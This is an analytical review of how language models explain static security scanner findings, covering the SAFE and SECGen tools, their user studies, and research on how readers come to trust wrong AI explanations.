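| Measure | Error it can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copy fixed fields | A wrong line or severity in those fields | The model gives a different value in its own sentences |
| Look up the CWE outside the model | A wrong weakness name | The tag fits the rule but not the program, like the one for Hibernate |
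| Label trace steps by fixed rules | Line 34 presented as the source | The model misdescribes a correctly labelled step |
| Require set sections and a note on each step | The omission of line 45 | The model fills a section with unsupported text |
| Read the rule and the code | The invented `sanitizeInput()` | The model misreads the code, or the answer lies outside it |
| Show the scanner's message | None, but the reader can spot a changed meaning | The message itself is wrong |

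The fixed rules may wrongly label a step as a sanitiser, which would falsely assure the model that the step makes data safe. Liu and Gao found that false assurances misled several models more than other false notes did.

SAFE also shows the developer which files and rules the model consulted, but not which lines support each sentence of the explanation.

The design is weakest on false positives. Johnson and colleagues forbid the model to judge whether a finding is real, because they want the scanner, whose rules people can audit, to decide that. In the web shop, the model would probably read line 33 along with the code around line 31, but it would not be allowed to call the finding a false positive. It would still have to fill in the form's questions about what an attacker gains and how an attack would work, although no attack can work. By following these instructions closely, the model could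 therefore produce an explanation that is more specific than the old one and just as misleading.

### How SAFE developed

The redesign followed three smaller evaluations. In the first, Johnson and colleagues compared a GPT-4-based prototype with Qodana, a scanner plugin from JetBrains. Twenty students and professionals looked at screenshots of findings from a public benchmark and judged whether each vulnerability was real. The ten who started with the prototype classified 52% of the findings correctly with it and 56% with Qodana. The ten who started with Qodana classified 30% correctly with the prototype and 24% with Qodana. Accuracy differed far more between the groups than between the tools, so the study could not show whether the explanations improved judgement.

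Participants gave the prototype an average of 4.24 out of 6 for explanation quality, compared with 3.45 for Qodana, and 13 of the 20 preferred the prototype. But they found the text too long and rated the detail of the repair advice lowest. Some noticed explanations that contradicted the scanner's verdict. Johnson and colleagues observed that the fixed structure sometimes led the model to present a false positive as a real vulnerability.

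In 2025, four security trainers rated the next version, which used GPT-4o and offered explanations for beginner, intermediate and advanced readers. Johnson and colleagues report that, in addition to the high marks for faithfulness, 90% of the accuracy ratings were "good" or "very good". Relevance was rated lower, with 35% of its ratings "poor", partly because the explanations for different levels overlapped. The trainers also complained that the text often merely rephrased the scanner's output and sometimes lacked repair advice.

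Johnson and colleagues then presented the plugin at a workshop with 19 people from industry and research. Six of them completed a survey, and their ratings averaged 3.5 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.2 and 3.8 on two questions about trust. The most experienced respondent gave the lowest rating for usefulness and the highest for trust, explaining that one trusts the underlying expert system. High trust in an explanation may therefore reflect the scanner's reputation rather than the explanation's text.

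The workshop participants liked the step-by-step view of the trace most, but could not always see how it related to the explanation. They also wanted repair examples from their own code so that they would not have to adapt generic ones. This feedback led to the notes on each trace step and to a model that reads the project.

### Comparing the two versions

Johnson and colleagues tested the redesign against the 2025 version with 24 participants, who each used both. Semgrep supplied ten findings, five real and five false, from a Java web application that the researchers' institute uses for training. The institute has never published the application, so the models were unlikely to have seen its code. The findings were split into two sets of five, and participants had 15 minutes per set to decide whether each finding was real and to propose a fix. Half the participants had less than a year of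 Java experience, and 14 had never used a static security scanner.

| Measure | 2025 version | Redesign | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score (0–100) | 77.3 | 85.0 | 0.011 |
| Correct verdicts on findings | 46% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Proposed fixes rated correct | 19% | 41% | 0.069 |
| Minutes per finding | 5.1 | 4.7 | 0.21 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good. Only the gain in usability is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

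The paper's abstract states that the odds of a correct fix were 2.6 times higher with the redesign. That number comes from a model of all four quality ratings, which range from no proposal to a correct one, so it describes the odds of a better rating in general. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.93 to 7.09, includes 1 (no difference), so the result is promising but could be due to chance.

Participants could also score well without understanding the defect, by finding the tool's suggested fix and repeating it. The grading rules counted such a proposal as correct if it was the right kind of fix for the weakness.

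The participants' verdicts on findings are weak evidence about either version. Someone who called every finding real would have been right half the time, about as often as the participants were. Most participants reached only two or three findings per set, so the study recorded 124 of the 240 possible decisions. Accuracy also depended more on the set of findings than on the tool, at 41% for one set and 64% for the other. Johnson and colleagues therefore treat the result as uninformative, not as evidence that the two versions are equally good.

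Agreement that the tool gave clear next steps rose by 0.67 on a five-point scale, the largest change among five questions about the explanations and interface. The increase was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.057). Trust in the tool's assessment rose by only 0.04.

In interviews, participants said the trace and the marked lines helped them locate and understand a finding. Six said these features raised their confidence, but two said the features made the work easier without making the assessment more believable. Johnson and colleagues conclude that links to the code help developers understand a verdict, not believe it. The interviews are weak evidence, because two researchers who coded the same four transcripts agreed on only 47% of the passages they compared. The flat trust rating does not necessarily count against the redesign, because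 half the findings were false and participants would have been wrong to trust every assessment more.

Even the gain in usability cannot be attributed to the inspection of code and rules, because the two versions differed in their layout, their sections, the way readers reached more detail and the method that produced the text. Many participants credited the organisation of the text, such as the short summary and fixed headings. In 13 sessions, the interviewers asked what would happen if each version's content appeared in the other's interface, and the answers again suggested that presentation explained the gain. To separate the effects, researchers would have to test all four combinations of old and new interface with old and new text generation.

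Johnson and colleagues also did not label the statements in either version's explanations as supported, distorted or invented, so they did not measure the faithfulness of individual claims. The experiment did not test whether a model that has read `OrderController.java` invents fewer functions, though that is a reasonable expectation.

### A complete report can still be unsupported

SAFE takes its what, why, where and how sections from SECGen, a tool by Mamede, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*. SECGen passes CodeQL's findings and the code to GPT-4o, which writes a report in five parts:

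- The header gives the weakness, severity and location.
- The summary states what the problem is, where it is, why it matters and how an attacker could exploit it.
- The program analysis describes the path from source to sink, or the sequence of events that causes the defect.
- The suggested fix contains code and an explanation.
- The methodology lists the tools that produced the report.

A checking program then recognises certain kinds of term in each part, such as a CWE number or a severity level, and tests whether the required ones are present. For the header, the rule is

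Header passes = (CWE number or security term) ∧ severity ∧ location

where ∧ means "and". The compliance score is the share of all such rules that the report satisfies.

For the web shop, the header "SQL injection (CWE-89) in `OrderController.java` at line 34, severity: critical" would pass because it contains every required kind of term, although the location is neither the source nor the sink and the scanner did not rate the finding critical. Correcting the line to 47 and the file to `OrderDao.java` would leave the score unchanged. If the scanner supplied no severity, inventing one would raise the score.

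Mamede and colleagues give a small-scale example of this. CodeQL reported a C function that returns a pointer to memory the program has already released, and rated the finding "warning". SECGen's report changes the rating to "Moderate" and adds an attack that CodeQL had not reported, in which someone makes the application call the function repeatedly. The attack may be possible, but the compliance check tests only whether the section contains suitable terms.

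In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers graded 420 explanations of 30 functions for factual quality and separately recorded whether each one covered the relevant behaviour. GPT-5.4 and the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B had each written seven explanations per function. The two reviewers rated 97.6% and 99.5% of GPT-5.4's explanations fully correct, respectively, but only 58% and 66% of the smaller model's. A good model can evidently explain single functions with few errors, while a weaker one makes many on the same kind of task.

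Mamede and colleagues tested SECGen's reports with 25 developers, 14 of whom had no experience of security work. Each developer tried to fix three C programs of about 100 lines each, using a report from SECGen for one, from CodeQL for another and from Amazon's assistant AmazonQ for the third. The developers understood the vulnerabilities better with SECGen than with AmazonQ, but no better than with CodeQL.

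According to the paper, developers needed only 67% as much time to fix a program correctly with SECGen's reports as with CodeQL's. The comparison leaves out AmazonQ because nobody fixed a program correctly with its report. The 67% appears to come from a statistical model that estimates 211 seconds for SECGen on the first program and 105 seconds more for CodeQL, since 211/316 is 67%.

The reports also differed in much more than structure. AmazonQ detected the vulnerability in only one of the three programs. CodeQL detected all three but suggested no fixes, whereas SECGen supplied a fix every time. Developers may have worked faster with SECGen's reports simply because they had code to copy. The evidence on the quality of their fixes is also unclear, because the paper's text and results table disagree. According to the text, CodeQL's reports led to more fixes that removed the vulnerability but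 changed the program's behaviour or interface. The table lists the same number under fixes that failed.

SECGen's reports also contained errors. One identified only part of the problem in a program with two instances of the vulnerability, and another suggested a fix that was not fully correct.

### Can readers catch the errors themselves?

Showing the scanner's message or the code beside an explanation helps only if readers use it to find mistakes. One view is that it lets them do so. The opposing view is that fluent, detailed text makes people accept errors they would otherwise question. No study has tested these views with deliberately wrong explanations of scanner findings, but related experiments support parts of both.

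In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. Two documents with the underlying evidence were available in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10–28% of people clicked them. This supports SAFE's choice to show the trace and the code inside the programming environment.

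Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Adding a written explanation did not significantly change either share, but it did make participants check less. They opened all the evidence 83% of the time when they had only a verdict and a certainty score, compared with 55–57% when they also had an explanation. Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment could not measure how much the evidence itself helped.

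The results are worse when the evidence is code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers could see the function and its description. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. One function returned the values shared by two lists, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion failed if the first list contained a shared value twice, and only 10% of the programmers noticed.

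Most of the tasks also included a comment, written by a language model, that described the assertion. Comments brought no overall benefit. Those that left out a condition reduced the odds of a right answer by 42% compared with exact comments (p = 0.037). They also raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5 compared with no comment. If an explanation of the web shop finding omitted line 45, it could have a similar effect, because each sentence would be true and the reader would have no sign that a step was missing.

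Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied readers who could not check the answers. They gave secondary-school graduates difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and could earn a bonus for judging correctly. There were five groups of 25 participants, and each group saw different material.

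| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Answer and an argument that it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Answer and a summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

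Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

False trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

The paper concludes that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Its results only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, but it raised acceptance of correct ones by almost 14. The full reasoning text left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. By the paper's own measure, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation.

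Participants did best when they saw arguments for and against the answer, and they accepted the fewest wrong answers. But the difference from seeing the answer alone was about seven judgements in a hundred, which chance could easily produce, and the main results include no significance tests. The participants were not developers and could not inspect any evidence.

Their opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to accuracy, as were the thumbs-up that developers gave to review comments. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation, although they accepted the most errors with it. Readers do sometimes lower their ratings when they notice an error. In *Understanding on the Edge* (2026), a study of explanations for software tests, a single hallucinated explanation markedly lowered the ratings for that test.

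Whether visible evidence helps probably depends on what the reader has to compare. Kaufman and Murali also asked ten programmers to think aloud, and found that assertions were easier to judge when people could match them part by part with the function's description. A developer who sees "line 34" beside a trace that begins at line 31 can make that kind of match. A claim that nothing validates `id` is much harder to test, because the developer has to search for a check that the text doesn't mention.

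SAFE's explanations resemble the one-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment, since the model must explain the scanner's verdict and may not dispute it. A two-sided version could also state what would make the finding false, for example "This attack fails if the program rejects non-digit characters before line 34." That sentence would prompt the developer to check line 33, while the scanner would still decide the verdict. Under the SARIF standard, a scanner's message should include such guidance, but neither SAFE nor SECGen requires a section for it.
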